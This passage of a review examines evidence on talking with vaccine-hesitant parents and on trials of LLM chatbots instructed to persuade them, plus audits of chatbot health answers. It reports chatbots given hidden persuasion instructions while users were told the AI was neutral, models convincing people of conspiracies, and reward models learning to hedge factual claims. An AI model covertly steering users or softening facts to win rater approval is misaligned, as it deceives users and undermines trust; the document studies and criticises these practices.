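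They have a point about the comparison, because "What do you want to do about shots?" offers neither the recommendation nor the information that a doctor sharing a decision would normally give. Opel's films compare a recommendation with the absence of one, so they don't show how parents respond to a clear recommendation followed by a real question, such as "I'd give him the measles vaccine today. What are you unsure about?" An assistant can easily answer this way without hiding anything from the parent.

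### Motivational interviewing

Therapists developed motivational interviewing to help people with drug and alcohol problems. The speaker draws out the person's own reasons for changing and offers information only with permission. *A field test of empathetic refutational and motivational interviewing* (Fasce, Mustață and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for vaccines. The speaker first builds some trust and finds out what matters most to the person, then gives information on that point, asking a question before and after. Finally, the speaker accepts that the decision belongs to the patient. The idea is that people hold more firmly to reasons they have put into words themselves than to reasons someone has pressed on them.

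A nurse might ask the mother who has put off her son's measles vaccine, "What bothers you most about it?" The mother says that everyone keeps pushing her. "You want to make this decision yourself, and to make it carefully," the nurse says. The mother agrees, and adds that her nephew was very ill with measles last year, so she does think about it. The nurse replies, "So you'd like to protect him from that. Could I tell you what waiting until school would mean?" When the mother nods, the nurse explains that her son would go nearly four years without protection, and that measles is spreading this year. Then she asks, "What do you make of that?"

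The nurse has chosen the fact about measles that bears on this mother's plan and tied it to a worry the mother raised, without softening the facts.

The best-known programme of this kind began in maternity wards in Quebec. Gagneur, Lemaître and colleagues (2018), in *A postpartum vaccination promotion intervention using motivational interviewing techniques*, offered mothers an interview a day or two after the birth and found higher vaccination coverage among their babies in the short term. The study measured actual vaccination, which makes its result more valuable than most. But the mothers weren't randomly assigned. According to the review *Psychological mechanisms and interventions directed at vaccination attitudes*, the study compared 1,140 babies with 1,343 others whose mothers had been screened out or hadn't agreed to take part. Mothers who agreed to the interview may well have been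 more willing to vaccinate in the first place.

In *Promoting vaccination in maternity wards* (Gagneur, Battista and colleagues, 2019), mothers in several Quebec hospitals were less hesitant and more inclined to vaccinate after a motivational interview than before it, but the study had no control group. *A postpartum intervention for vaccination promotion by midwives using motivational interviews*, a French study, randomly assigned mothers and found that the interview reduced hesitancy, though lower hesitancy does not necessarily lead to more vaccination. Quebec's health ministry has since trained vaccination advisers to offer an interview to every new mother.

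The strictest test so far combined motivational interviewing with the presumptive opening. In *Tiered Clinician Vaccine Communication Strategy to Improve Childhood Vaccine Uptake*, Opel, Robinson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 24 clinics in Washington and Colorado. In half of them, clinicians learned to use the presumptive opening and switch to motivational interviewing if a parent resisted. They then followed 937 children whose parents had negative attitudes to vaccines, and used vaccination records to count how many days each child was overdue for eight vaccines by the age of 19 months.

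The researchers found no overall effect from the training. The ratio of overdue time between the two groups was 1.06, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.63. In the trained clinics 22.2 per cent of children had every dose on time, compared with 18.2 per cent in the others, a difference that chance could easily produce. In Washington alone the figures were 30.0 and 17.0 per cent, a statistically significant difference, but in Colorado the trained clinics did slightly worse. The researchers hadn't planned to analyse the states separately and can't explain why their results differed.

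An interval from 0.69 to 1.63 leaves room for a large benefit or a large harm. One reason it is so wide is that families at the same clinic resembled each other more than the researchers had expected. With N families in clinics of m families each, and a correlation of ρ between families at the same clinic, the trial gives roughly as much information as this many unrelated families:

N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

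The researchers had planned for 600 families, 25 per clinic, and a correlation within clinics (ρ) of 0.02, which is equivalent to about 405 independent families. They recruited 937 families, about 39 per clinic, but ρ was 0.09, which reduced the equivalent to about 212. The pandemic also stopped them from filming visits, so they can't say how often the clinicians used the method. By the standard this report applies to herbal remedies, the combined method is closer to "untested" than to "shown not to work". *Successful Interventions to Improve Pediatric Vaccine Uptake in Hesitant Cohorts* notes that the American Academy of Pediatrics had already included both methods in its March 2024 advice. The experiments that support them mostly involved adolescents and the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical cancer.

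### Affirming a concern before refuting a claim

The empathetic refutational interview adds a step to motivational interviewing for telling someone that a belief is false, which clinicians often want help with. The speaker asks about the person's concerns, affirms whatever is reasonable in them, explains why the false claim is wrong, and then gives facts about the vaccine.

The method assumes that a motive such as fear or distrust often lies behind a false claim, and that people resist a correction less if it doesn't challenge that motive. Suppose a father says that drug companies are hiding the link between MMR and autism. Someone correcting him can agree that companies have concealed harmful results before, then explain that researchers in several countries have looked for this link without finding it. The father can accept the correction while still distrusting drug companies.

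Holford and colleagues tested the steps in *The Empathetic Refutational Interview to tackle vaccine misconceptions* (2024), which reports four online experiments. Their 2,545 British participants were mostly negative or undecided about vaccines, according to The Communication Initiative. In the later experiments, participants read a forum exchange in which a man called Tom objects to vaccines and a Dr Jones replies. The fourth experiment, with 700 people, is the most informative because it separates the affirmation from the refutation. Some participants saw Dr Jones merely assert that the vaccines are safe and effective. Others saw a full refutation that began "That's not true", and others saw the same refutation after an affirmation of Tom's concern. Their average ratings were:

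| Rating | Assertion only | Refutation only | Affirmation and refutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the reply (1 to 7) | 3.05 | 3.19 | 3.83 |
| How compelling it was (1 to 7) | 2.72 | 3.68 | 4.13 |
| Openness to hearing more (1 to 7) | 3.79 | 3.81 | 4.16 |
| Trust in Dr Jones (1 to 5) | 2.56 | 2.84 | 3.03 |

Most of the gain in how compelling people found the reply came from giving an argument at all. Compared with the plain refutation, adding the affirmation clearly increased only people's support for the reply. The other gains were small enough to be due to chance.

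Neither version changed views of vaccination much. On a seven-point scale, acceptance of vaccines rose by 0.13 among people who saw the whole interview and by 0.09 among those who saw the version without affirmation. It rose by 0.15 among people who got the facts about vaccines with no refutation, and by 0.02 in the control group. The affirmation improved people's opinion of what the doctor said, but the whole interview shifted their opinion of vaccines only about as much as the facts alone did.

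It seems the affirmation also has to come from the speaker. In *A self-affirmation exercise does not improve intentions to vaccinate*, Reavis, Ebbs and colleagues (2017) asked some of 585 parents to reflect on their most important values, a technique psychologists use to make people less defensive. The exercise didn't make parents with negative attitudes more willing to vaccinate, and may have made them less so. When an assistant tells a hesitant mother how much she loves her child, it is closer to this exercise than to Dr Jones's approach of affirming a particular worry and then answering it.

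Fasce and colleagues tested empathetic refutation and motivational interviewing in real consultations in Romania. They assigned 30 family doctors to training in one of the two methods or to no training. The doctors then talked with 334 patients hesitant about the flu or HPV vaccine. Willingness rose most with empathetic refutation, but those patients had started out the least willing and had the most room to rise. After adjustment for initial willingness and differences between doctors, their willingness was still higher than the control group's (6.24 against 5.46 on the study's scale). The average for motivational interviewing, 6.06, was not clearly different from the control group's. Patients of doctors trained in motivational interviewing were 34 per cent more likely to say they had booked a vaccination. The increase for empathetic refutation was 28 per cent, just short of statistical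 significance.

With only ten doctors per method, the study can't show which method is better. It also measured bookings rather than vaccinations, and the doctors had some choice over whom they spoke to. One doctor said in an interview that they had picked patients with whom there would be "something to discuss", and thought the method hard to use with a labourer who only knew how to mix cement. Training may also matter less than the researchers hoped. Holford, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Piloting short empathetic refutational interview modules in clinical training*, found that an hour's course made British clinicians more confident about discussing vaccines, but so did an hour of ordinary group discussion.

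### Messengers and communities

Some researchers and health services have changed who gives health advice rather than the advice itself. Marcella Alsan, who co-wrote the study of Tuskegee's effects on Black men's health, and two colleagues later invited several hundred Black men to a free clinic in Oakland, California, and randomly assigned each to a Black or a non-Black male doctor. The men first saw a photograph of their doctor and chose from a list of preventive services, which included a flu vaccine and blood tests for diabetes and cholesterol. The two groups made similar choices. After talking with the doctor, they could change their choices, and the men who saw a Black doctor then accepted more services, especially those that involved a needle.

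The study measured the care the men actually received, and every doctor offered the same services. The photographs alone made little difference, so something in the conversation must have mattered, such as how freely the men talked about their health. The study's weakness is that it had few doctors, so a few Black doctors who were unusually good with patients could have produced much the same result.

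The evidence from whole communities is less clear. In 2003, political and religious leaders in Kano and some other states of northern Nigeria stopped polio vaccination because of claims that the vaccine sterilised girls. Kano resumed the following year, after its leaders agreed to use vaccine from Indonesia, a mainly Muslim country. Over the next decade, emirs, village heads and imams regularly took part in the campaign, vaccinating children from their own families in public and going with health workers to households that had refused. In 2020 an independent commission certified Africa free of wild poliovirus.

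Nobody can say how much the leaders contributed to that success, because the programme was also hiring local women as vaccinators, mapping villages it had missed and offering treatment for other illnesses. But the boycott is fairly strong evidence that such leaders matter, since many families followed them in refusing. Trusted messengers can spread false claims as effectively as true ones. They also have to avoid promising too much. The oral polio vaccine contains a live, weakened virus, which in rare cases regains strength and spreads where too few children have had the vaccine, as happened in northern Nigeria. An imam who had told families that the vaccine carried no risk would have lost some of their trust, with good reason.

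The West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016 shows how a health service can change a custom without compromising on medical facts, although the example concerns burials rather than vaccines. The body of someone who has died of Ebola is highly infectious, and relatives in much of the region wash and touch the dead before burial. At first, teams in protective suits often took bodies away with little explanation, and Liberia's government ordered cremation in the capital. Some families responded by hiding deaths and burying relatives in secret. Later, health workers, anthropologists and religious leaders worked out burials that families could agree to. Relatives still could not touch the body without protection, but they could choose the shroud, pray, watch from a safe distance and know where the grave was. Muslim families could accept a dry form of ablution in place of washing.

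Again there was no comparison group. Treatment beds, contact tracing and people's own caution all increased as the epidemic declined, so it is unknown how much of the decline was due to the new burials. Their advantage over the old ones is easier to see, because a burial team can only make a funeral safe if the family reports the death.

### Whether respect requires weaker facts

In these studies, respect mainly affects how people rate the speaker, whether they stay in the conversation and, in Oakland, what care they accept. Little is known about whether it keeps them in care longer, because most of the trials ended with the visit or soon after. These effects don't depend on changing any factual claim, so a nurse can ask permission before discussing vaccines and still state the same measles risk.

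None of these trials shows that respectful wording works only if the factual statement is weaker. The fourth experiment with Dr Jones comes closest to testing this. In both versions of the refutation, the argument is that nobody can know in advance how a disease will affect them and that the recommended vaccines protect well against severe illness. The warmer version got more support.

However, the study didn't test warmth alone. Holford and colleagues used software to count markers of politeness in both sets of texts and found more hedges in the affirming ones, which also left out the sentence "That's not true". They had readers rate the replies but didn't check what readers thought Dr Jones had said about Tom's claim. Some may have liked the warmer reply because they missed the disagreement. To find out, researchers would need to test four versions of a reply (warm and firm, warm and hedged,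 cold and firm, cold and hedged) and ask readers afterwards whether the doctor thought the claim was true.

In practice, a doctor in a hurry may agree with a patient's false claim instead of affirming the concern behind it, because agreeing is easier. One Romanian doctor trained in motivational interviewing told Fasce and colleagues about having stopped contradicting patients and always saying "Yes, it's true" before offering another side. Neither motivational interviewing nor empathetic refutation teaches this. Motivational interviewing asks the speaker to accept the patient's right to decide, and empathetic refutation affirms a concern without endorsing the misinformation.

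An assistant could learn the same mistake during training. The Communication Initiative gives "Perhaps we could consider this information" as a more receptive phrase than "That's not correct". The "perhaps" there softens an invitation, but if raters prefer answers with such phrases, a reward model may learn to score "perhaps" highly wherever it appears, including in factual claims such as "perhaps the vaccine doesn't cause autism". A developer could guard against this by having raters judge tone and accuracy separately, and by checking that a warmer draft gives the same figures and verdict as a blunter one.

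### From the clinic to a text assistant

Dr Jones's replies were text on a screen, so these experiments are closer to an AI assistant's work than a clinic visit is. But participants were judging a doctor's answer to someone else. A parent reading an answer about her own child may be more defensive, or may care more about whether it is right. Chatbot trials can test this directly.

Other methods lose something essential when an assistant uses them. A presumptive opening works in a clinic partly because someone is standing there with the vaccine and silence counts as consent. An assistant can recommend a vaccine, but the parent still has to book an appointment and remember to go. Offering to find a clinic or draft a message to one might help her more than a better opening sentence.

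A family doctor can also leave a subject alone and return to it next month. An assistant can't count on the user coming back, even if it keeps notes on earlier conversations, which limits how much it should borrow from motivational interviewing. If a mother asks "Can the measles vaccine wait until he starts school?" and the assistant responds with a question about her feelings, she may close the window without getting the fact she asked for. Her question already gives the assistant permission to inform her, so it should first say that waiting leaves her son exposed to measles, and then ask what makes her want to wait.

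An assistant also doesn't share anyone's background. It may have a lot of information about Hausa families or Black Americans, but the men in Oakland were responding to a person, and an assistant that spoke as if it belonged to the user's community would be deceiving her. It would also be deceptive for an assistant to say "we" as Dr Jones does, or to hint that it would vaccinate its own children. It can instead ask whom she trusts and help her prepare questions for that person, who might be a midwife or a doctor from her own community.

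The assistant at least has more time than a doctor, and can answer a tenth question as patiently as the first. Doctors in all three Romanian groups, including those with no training, said patients were pleased to have an unhurried conversation, and several said they rarely had time for one.

But an AI can't see the patient. A nurse can notice that a child is breathing too fast, or that a mother who says "fine" looks frightened, and a doctor can check the child's record before recommending a vaccine. The measles vaccine contains a live, weakened virus, so doctors don't give it to children with severely weakened immune systems. A parent who types a one-line question may not think to mention her son's leukaemia treatment, because everyone at the clinic already knows about it.

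## Chatbots that talk with hesitant parents

*Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI chatbot with a government leaflet that parents can already get. The trial involved 1,297 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada, recruited through two websites that pay people to take part in studies. Each had a child aged 11 to 17 (12 to 17 in Britain) who hadn't had the HPV vaccine, or might not have had it. On average, the parents rated their likelihood of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 on a scale from 0 to 100.

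The researchers randomly assigned the parents to four groups. About a week after the first survey, one group saw no message, and another had their own country's official leaflet on screen for at least three minutes. The other two groups each chatted for at least three minutes with a different chatbot based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Both chatbots were told to "very effectively persuade" the parent, starting with the reason for not vaccinating that the parent had rated most important. The default chatbot wrote in GPT-4o's usual style, often with paragraphs and bullet points. The conversational one had to keep each message to three sentences.

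The table shows how many points higher each group's intention was than that of the parents who saw no message, with 95 per cent confidence intervals:

| When parents answered | Leaflet | Default chatbot | Conversational chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 13.5 (9.2 to 17.8) | 12.1 (7.6 to 16.7) | 8.4 (4.3 to 12.5) |
| After 15 days | 6.1 (2.4 to 9.8) | 3.3 (−0.4 to 6.9) | 3.8 (0.3 to 7.3) |
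| After 45 days | 5.9 (2.1 to 9.7) | 3.7 (−0.1 to 7.5) | 3.0 (−0.7 to 6.6) |

Researchers often convert such gains to Cohen's d, which allows comparison between studies that used different scales:

d = (average in one group − average in the other) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary. Sehgal and colleagues used a standard deviation of about 25 points, which is the variation that remained after allowing for each parent's starting intention. This gives an immediate gain of d = 0.53 for the leaflet, 0.48 for the default chatbot and 0.33 for the conversational one. If answers followed a bell curve, a d of 0.53 would mean that the average parent who read the leaflet ended up more willing than about 70 per cent of similar parents who saw nothing.

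By day 45 the leaflet's gain in points had fallen by a little over half, but its d had fallen by about two-thirds, to 0.17, because the answers varied more by then. The wider spread was probably due in part to the researchers entering an intention of 100 for every parent who reported that the child had now had the vaccine.

Neither chatbot did better than the leaflet at any point. The conversational chatbot did significantly worse at first, perhaps because it gave parents less to read. It wrote about 370 words per conversation, compared with 820 for the default chatbot and roughly 600 to 700 in the leaflets. TechTarget reports that Sharath Chandra Guntuku, the senior researcher, said the leaflet's effect lasted longer than the chatbot's, but the evidence for that is thin. After 45 days the leaflet's gain was statistically significant and the default chatbot's narrowly missed significance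 (p = 0.053), but the gap between them was only 2.2 points, which chance could easily produce (p = 0.28).

No group reported significantly more vaccinations than the parents who saw no message. But only 82 parents said by day 45 that their child had had the vaccine, so the estimates are very imprecise. The odds ratio for the default chatbot was 1.72, with an interval from 0.89 to 3.31, which allows for a slight fall in the odds or a tripling. These results therefore do little to show whether the chatbots affect vaccination. Alison Buttenheim, one of the researchers, told Penn Engineering, in *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools*, that "vaccination is more than a communication problem", since parents who change their minds still have to find the time, the money and a doctor.

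### Dropout, and an old model

Many parents left before the researchers could measure whether the chatbot had changed their minds. About 19 per cent of each chatbot group did not answer the question about vaccination intention after the conversation, compared with 13 per cent of the leaflet group and 10 per cent of the group with no message. Some may have left because a reply could take 30 seconds to appear, and others because they disliked the pressure. Those who left had been slightly more hesitant at the start.

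Sehgal and colleagues estimated the missing answers statistically from what they knew about each parent. This works if parents who left would have responded much like similar parents who stayed. If instead neither the chatbot nor the leaflet had any effect on the people who gave no answer, the default chatbot's immediate gain would fall from 12.1 points to about 9.8, and the leaflet's from 13.5 to about 11.7. Both would still have worked in the short term, but the chatbot would have trailed the leaflet by slightly more.

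The trial ran in March and April 2025 with a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, and a medical journal published it in June 2026, according to Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute. GPT-4o was old by then. A newer model may well be more persuasive, but that doesn't help a parent who can't get an appointment.

A larger American trial had much the same result with an even older model. In October 2025, *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent* enrolled 7,368 people who had unvaccinated children or no children yet. GPT-4 Turbo, which was also told to persuade them, raised the intention to vaccinate a son by 9.7 points and a daughter by 7.7. A CDC brochure raised these intentions by 8.0 and 5.5 points, and the differences between chatbot and brochure weren't significant. More people's intention rose by over 30 points with the chatbot, so it may help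 a minority a great deal, but the researchers only decided to look for this afterwards. Sehgal and colleagues also cite an earlier trial in which a GPT-4 chatbot beat a CDC brochure, but the parents in it had spent far longer with the chatbot.

### Chatbots that changed what people did

Two trials in China did find changes in behaviour. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) randomised whole classes at ten middle schools in Shanghai and Anhui Province and analysed data from 2,671 parents of unvaccinated girls. Parents in half of the classes could use an HPV chatbot for two weeks, while parents in the other half got only the usual local vaccine promotion.

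In the chatbot group, 7.1 per cent of parents booked or obtained a vaccination for their daughter, compared with 1.8 per cent in the other group. Most of these were bookings, which the parents reported themselves. Bookings counted because the most popular vaccine was scarce and the wait was often half a year or more. Official records showed that 17 girls in the chatbot group had received a dose, compared with one in the other group, which is about one extra vaccinated girl for every 80 parents. Parents in the chatbot group were also more likely to consult health professionals about the vaccine (49 per cent compared with 18 per cent).

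The median session lasted 2.9 minutes and a typical parent logged in once, so longer conversations don't explain the result. Nor did the chatbot make parents more willing to vaccinate, since willingness fell slightly in both groups. Nearly three-quarters of these parents had been willing from the start, whereas most parents in the trial by Sehgal and colleagues had been unwilling. The Chinese parents seem to have lacked practical information and a prompt to act. The chatbot, built on GPT-4, drew its answers from a database, checked by public health experts, that covered prices, types of vaccine, clinics and how to book. Coordinators also sent parents the chatbot link every four days.

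Hou and colleagues acknowledge that these reminders may have kept the vaccine on parents' minds regardless of what the chatbot said. The other group got no reminders and no new material, so the trial can't show whether a good leaflet, sent just as often, would have worked as well.

The second trial had a stronger comparison but studied older people rather than parents. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults*, enrolled 374 people in Hong Kong aged 65 or over who had never had the vaccine against pneumococcal disease, a cause of pneumonia. The vaccine is free there for people of that age. At monthly sessions over three months, the chatbot first asked whether each person intended to get vaccinated, then chose what to show. People who did not intend to saw a doctor explain the risk of the disease. People who were considering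 it saw a video about the vaccine's effectiveness and side effects. For people who planned to get vaccinated within a month, the chatbot listed nearby hospitals with their opening hours and asked them to choose a time and place.

The comparison group also used a chatbot, which sent everyone a standard video each month. A year after the sessions, 29.4 per cent of the first group had got the vaccine, compared with 18.7 per cent of the comparison group. That is roughly one extra vaccination for every nine people. Everyone vaccinated in either group sent in a receipt.

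Little of this gain can have come from free conversation, because the chatbot followed fixed rules and answered questions by matching keywords to prepared answers. Only 70 of the 187 people who had access to it asked any question. A similar design had already raised flu vaccination among older people in Hong Kong, as Wang, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *Chatbot-Delivered Online Intervention to Promote Seasonal Influenza Vaccination During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. In Argentina, a WhatsApp chatbot nearly doubled COVID-19 vaccination compared with one-way reminders, according to *Stakeholder Experiences With the Pneumococcal Conjugate Vaccine Chatbot*.

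A developer who wants more children vaccinated should probably work more on practical help than on persuasive wording, at least for parents who are already willing to vaccinate. Guntuku's team seems to agree. According to TechTarget, they suggest testing a chatbot that can schedule the appointment itself.

### Newer models and distrustful parents

There seems to be no published trial yet of a 2026 AI model with vaccine-hesitant parents. *Designing for Adolescent Voice in Health Decisions* (2026) describes an American project that might have added to the evidence, in which an animated character talks about the HPV vaccine with parents and, in one group, with their children too. The researchers planned to enrol 875 parent-child pairs, but had randomised only 21 when the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, ended its support. The agency wrote in its termination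 letter that its policy was not to prioritise research into why people hesitate over vaccines.

*Informational briefing followed by LLM-guided motivational interview increases MMR vaccination intent* reports a small trial on the measles vaccine from August and September 2025. In it, 180 hesitant American parents either read about the MMR vaccine and then had a motivational interview with an AI, or read and chatted about car seats. Intention to vaccinate was about one point higher in the vaccine group on a scale from 1 to 7. That is a sizeable gain, but the car seat group received no vaccine information at all. Leaflets alone did well in the HPV trials, so the reading may account for much of the gain here.

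The most informative trial on distrust is *Critically examining the potential for Generative AI conversations to reduce vaccine skepticism*, in which 743 vaccine sceptics either read a fact sheet that corrected myths or exchanged three rounds of messages with ChatGPT. ChatGPT reduced participants' confidence in their sceptical beliefs by 6.4 per cent and their intention to refuse a COVID vaccine by 4.3 per cent, while the fact sheet reduced each by less than 1.9 per cent. But ChatGPT worked best on people who doubted the vaccine's effectiveness, and had only a limited effect on those who mistrusted institutions. Its effect on the intention to refuse was also smaller a month later.

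This is roughly what Goldenberg's "crisis of trust" account would predict. A chatbot can supply a missing fact about effectiveness in three messages, but it can't change an institution's record. It may even remind a distrustful person of that record by citing the institution.

### Whether a chatbot should persuade

One argument for persuasion is that a parent who refuses the HPV vaccine is risking other people's health rather than her own. Her child may get cancer decades later, and may pass the virus to partners who had no say. The vaccine prevents about 90 per cent of the cancers that HPV causes, according to Sehgal and colleagues, so there is little doubt about which choice is safer. Health agencies already try to persuade people. The CDC leaflet in the trial has the line "HPV vaccination is cancer prevention", and hardly anyone would call that manipulation. A chatbot that stays strictly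 neutral could also mislead a parent by making the two choices seem equally well supported.

These are good reasons to recommend the vaccine, but they don't justify hiding the attempt to persuade. Before the chat, parents in the trial by Sehgal and colleagues read that its purpose was to see how people and AI "can engage around complicated topics", and that "AI is neutral and nonjudgmental". The chatbot was instructed to persuade them. In one sample conversation, it claimed to have spoken with many parents and said it was there to provide the information needed for "the best choice for your child". The parents had agreed to take part in a study, which a university ethics board had approved. Researchers also have a reason to keep their aims vague, because participants may otherwise give the answers they think are wanted, but a clinic using the same wording with its patients would not have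 that reason.

A hidden instruction also makes the chatbot's reassurance weak evidence, just as an agency's reassurance is weak evidence if it would call any vaccine safe. A parent who finds out about the instruction should give the reassurance little weight, even if everything the chatbot told her was true. She can still check the studies it cited, but few parents will.

The strongest practical objection is that the same method also works for falsehoods. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model was effective at convincing them of it. So a chatbot's success in changing minds doesn't show that it is right, and whoever writes its instructions can choose which side it argues. Millions of private conversations, each fitted to one person's worries, are also much harder to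 check for misleading claims than a leaflet that anyone can read. In these experiments, the newest models wrote about 2,600 words per conversation, while participants wrote about 120.

Little is known about how people would react if they discovered a chatbot's hidden purpose. In *Working with Large Language Models to Enhance Messaging Effectiveness for Vaccine Confidence* (Gullison and Fu, 2025), 138 people rated pairs of vaccine messages and then learned that ChatGPT had rewritten half of them. Most reacted favourably, but they were paid survey-takers judging short public messages. Learning that a machine edited a tweet is very different from learning that it had been trying to influence you. The CIA's fake vaccination drive in Pakistan is a more worrying precedent, because the discovery of its hidden purpose made false stories about vaccines easier to believe.

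### Recommending openly

An assistant can avoid most of these problems by stating its recommendation and the reasons for it. If a parent asks about the HPV vaccine, the assistant might recommend it and explain that it prevents most of the cancers the virus causes and works best before a child is exposed. It should also mention the drawbacks without being asked, such as a sore arm, sometimes fainting, and no protection against some types of the virus. If the parent objects, the assistant should answer the objection, and if the parent still says no, it should stop trying to persuade them.

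This differs from persuasion in what the developer optimises. An assistant trained to raise a parent's intention to vaccinate as far as possible may learn to leave out the risk of fainting. One test is whether the assistant would still work if the developer showed the parent its instructions.

Some persuasive chatbots would do badly on that test. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments in which some participants were warned before talking with a model instructed to shift their views. The warning reduced the shift by about 46 per cent. The label "AI" alone may not have this effect, since ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment in which the conversations reduced such beliefs whether people thought they were talking with a human or a machine. People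 seem to be put on guard by learning that a chatbot is meant to persuade them, so a notice that says only "you are talking with an AI" leaves out what they would most want to know.

If warnings worked equally well for vaccines, the default chatbot's immediate gain of 12.1 points would fall to about 6.5. This honesty would leave some children unprotected if the lost points would have led to vaccinations, but no trial has shown that those points have that effect. The leaflets were open about who wrote them and what they recommended, and they did at least as well as the chatbots. The HPV chatbot in China was also fairly open, since parents had a letter explaining the study before they used it. The leaflet results give only limited support for openness, though, because readers had to keep the page on screen for three minutes, which parents at home might not do.

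A health agency has more freedom to campaign than a general assistant, because promoting vaccines is part of its job and a parent who opens a chatbot with the agency's name on it knows roughly what to expect, as with a leaflet. But the name will put off some of the people the agency most wants to reach, because they distrust the agency. What the chatbot promotes also depends on who runs the agency. The CDC's current leaders could instruct the same system to raise doubts about vaccines and autism, and it would probably do so just as fluently.

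A general assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude has no public mandate to promote anything, and a parent who asks it about a vaccine reasonably expects it to answer her question. If she learns that it was steering her on vaccines, she has reason to wonder whether it also steers her on other subjects she might ask about, such as her mortgage or her mother's herbal tea. A developer might promise to persuade people only where the evidence is clear and other people are at risk, but it would have to decide privately which subjects qualify, and many users would disagree with its choices.

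In practice the two kinds overlap, because a clinic can build its own chatbot by giving a general model private instructions. Sehgal and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, using instructions a few sentences long. A parent can't see the instructions and may recognise only the model's style, so the clinic has to tell her on the first screen who runs the chatbot and that it recommends the vaccine.

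## How current assistants answer, and what developers tell them to do

Most people who ask an AI about a vaccine or a remedy use a general assistant that has no instructions from a clinic. Its answer can go wrong in two opposite ways. Suppose a mother in Lagos asks what to give her son, who has malaria. An assistant that lists malaria drugs and bitter-leaf tea as two options and leaves her to choose creates a false balance. An assistant that calls the tea a superstition, or never mentions it, makes the opposite error. She may already be making the tea, and she still doesn't know whether her son can drink it while he takes the drugs.

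Researchers have looked for both errors, though mostly in models that newer ones have replaced. They have much better evidence on false balance and accuracy than on neglect.

### False balance

For *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026), Tiller and colleagues put 50 questions each to ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, DeepSeek and Grok in February 2025. All five companies have since released newer models. The questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, and the researchers worded them to push the chatbots towards misinformation or bad advice. Two experts in each field rated the answers. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, an answer counted as problematic if a person who followed it without professional guidance might plausibly choose an ineffective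 treatment or come to harm. The experts rated 49.6 per cent of the 250 answers as problematic (30 per cent somewhat and 19.6 per cent highly).

That figure covers more than false balance. The raters paid particular attention to whether a chatbot treated scientific and unscientific claims as equals, but they also marked answers for accuracy and completeness, so an answer could fail because it left out a warning. Particle.news' *BMJ Open Audit Finds Consumer AI Chatbots Frequently Give Problematic Health Advice* gives an example of the false balance they found, where answers about cancer named unproven alternatives alongside chemotherapy.

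Open questions, which usually asked for a list, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers, and closed questions, which often had one correct answer, produced the other nine. In *When AI gets health questions wrong*, Jeukendrup, a co-author of the audit, suggests that giving a model more freedom leaves more room for speculation and false balance. A list also makes its items look equal. If someone asks for five ways to treat a cancer and only three work, a good answer has to list only those three, but raters may well prefer one that lists five.

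The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, and worst on nutrition. One likely reason is that doctors and health agencies have spent years publishing corrections of vaccine myths, which are in the models' training data. But a different pair of experts rated each field, so part of the ranking may reflect strict raters in nutrition or lenient ones in vaccines. The audit had no category for traditional medicine. Nutrition is probably the closest match, because in both fields people make many more claims than anyone has tested. The good result for vaccines may therefore not carry over to herbal teas.

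The researchers acknowledge that their loaded questions may overstate how often chatbots give bad answers. But real users also ask loaded questions, like the parent who distrusts the people "pushing" the measles vaccine.

BMJ Group's report that 29 of Grok's 50 answers were highly problematic is probably wrong. An even spread of the 49 highly problematic answers would give each of the five chatbots about ten. Tiller and colleagues report a z-score of 2.07 for Grok, which measures how far it departs from an even spread and corresponds to about 15 highly problematic answers. The 29 figure is more likely the total number of Grok's problematic answers, including those that were not highly problematic. Overall, the five chatbots didn't differ significantly in quality.

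When the audit's researchers asked chatbots for scientific sources, the median reference list was only 40 per cent complete, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate one. If an assistant answers a distrustful parent by citing studies instead of an agency, and the parent looks up a paper and finds that it doesn't exist, the parent has good reason to doubt everything else in the answer.

The chatbots refused to answer only two of 250 questions. Both refusals came from Meta AI, and one was on alternative cancer treatments. A refusal avoids false balance but doesn't help a patient who already has an herb at home and wants to know whether it interferes with her chemotherapy.

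### Accuracy on vaccine questions

Chen, Wass and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge*, tested the factual knowledge of 13 models with VaxEval, a set of 1,886 multiple-choice questions about 14 vaccines. On average, the models answered 86.0 per cent of questions correctly in English, 83.7 per cent in Spanish and 80.0 per cent in Chinese. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Reka Core and Yi-Lightning in October 2024, and GPT-4.5, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek-V3, Grok 3, Qwen 2.5 and GLM-4 in July 2025. They list eight of the 13 as retired or being phased out by October 2025.

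The ranking of languages is uncertain. Each average covers three ways of asking: the question alone, the question after some worked examples, and the question with an instruction to reason step by step. With the question alone, which is closest to what a parent would type, the models scored 90.3 per cent in Spanish, 85.0 in English and 79.9 in Chinese. The Spanish average fell below the English one only because the Spanish score dropped to 70.6 when the models were told to reason step by step. The questions in the three languages also weren't translations of each other. When Chen and colleagues put 100 matched questions to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, they found no clear difference between languages, although 100 questions are too few to rule out a gap of a few points. All three languages have an enormous amount of text online, so these scores are poor evidence of how a model would do in Hausa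 or Kinyarwanda.

The results by type of question are more informative. The models did best on vaccine myths (93.0 per cent correct) and worst on dosing and schedules and on types of vaccine (82.5 per cent each). A parent who asks whether the measles vaccine can wait until school is asking about a schedule, and the models were less accurate on those questions than on myths such as the claim that the vaccine causes autism.

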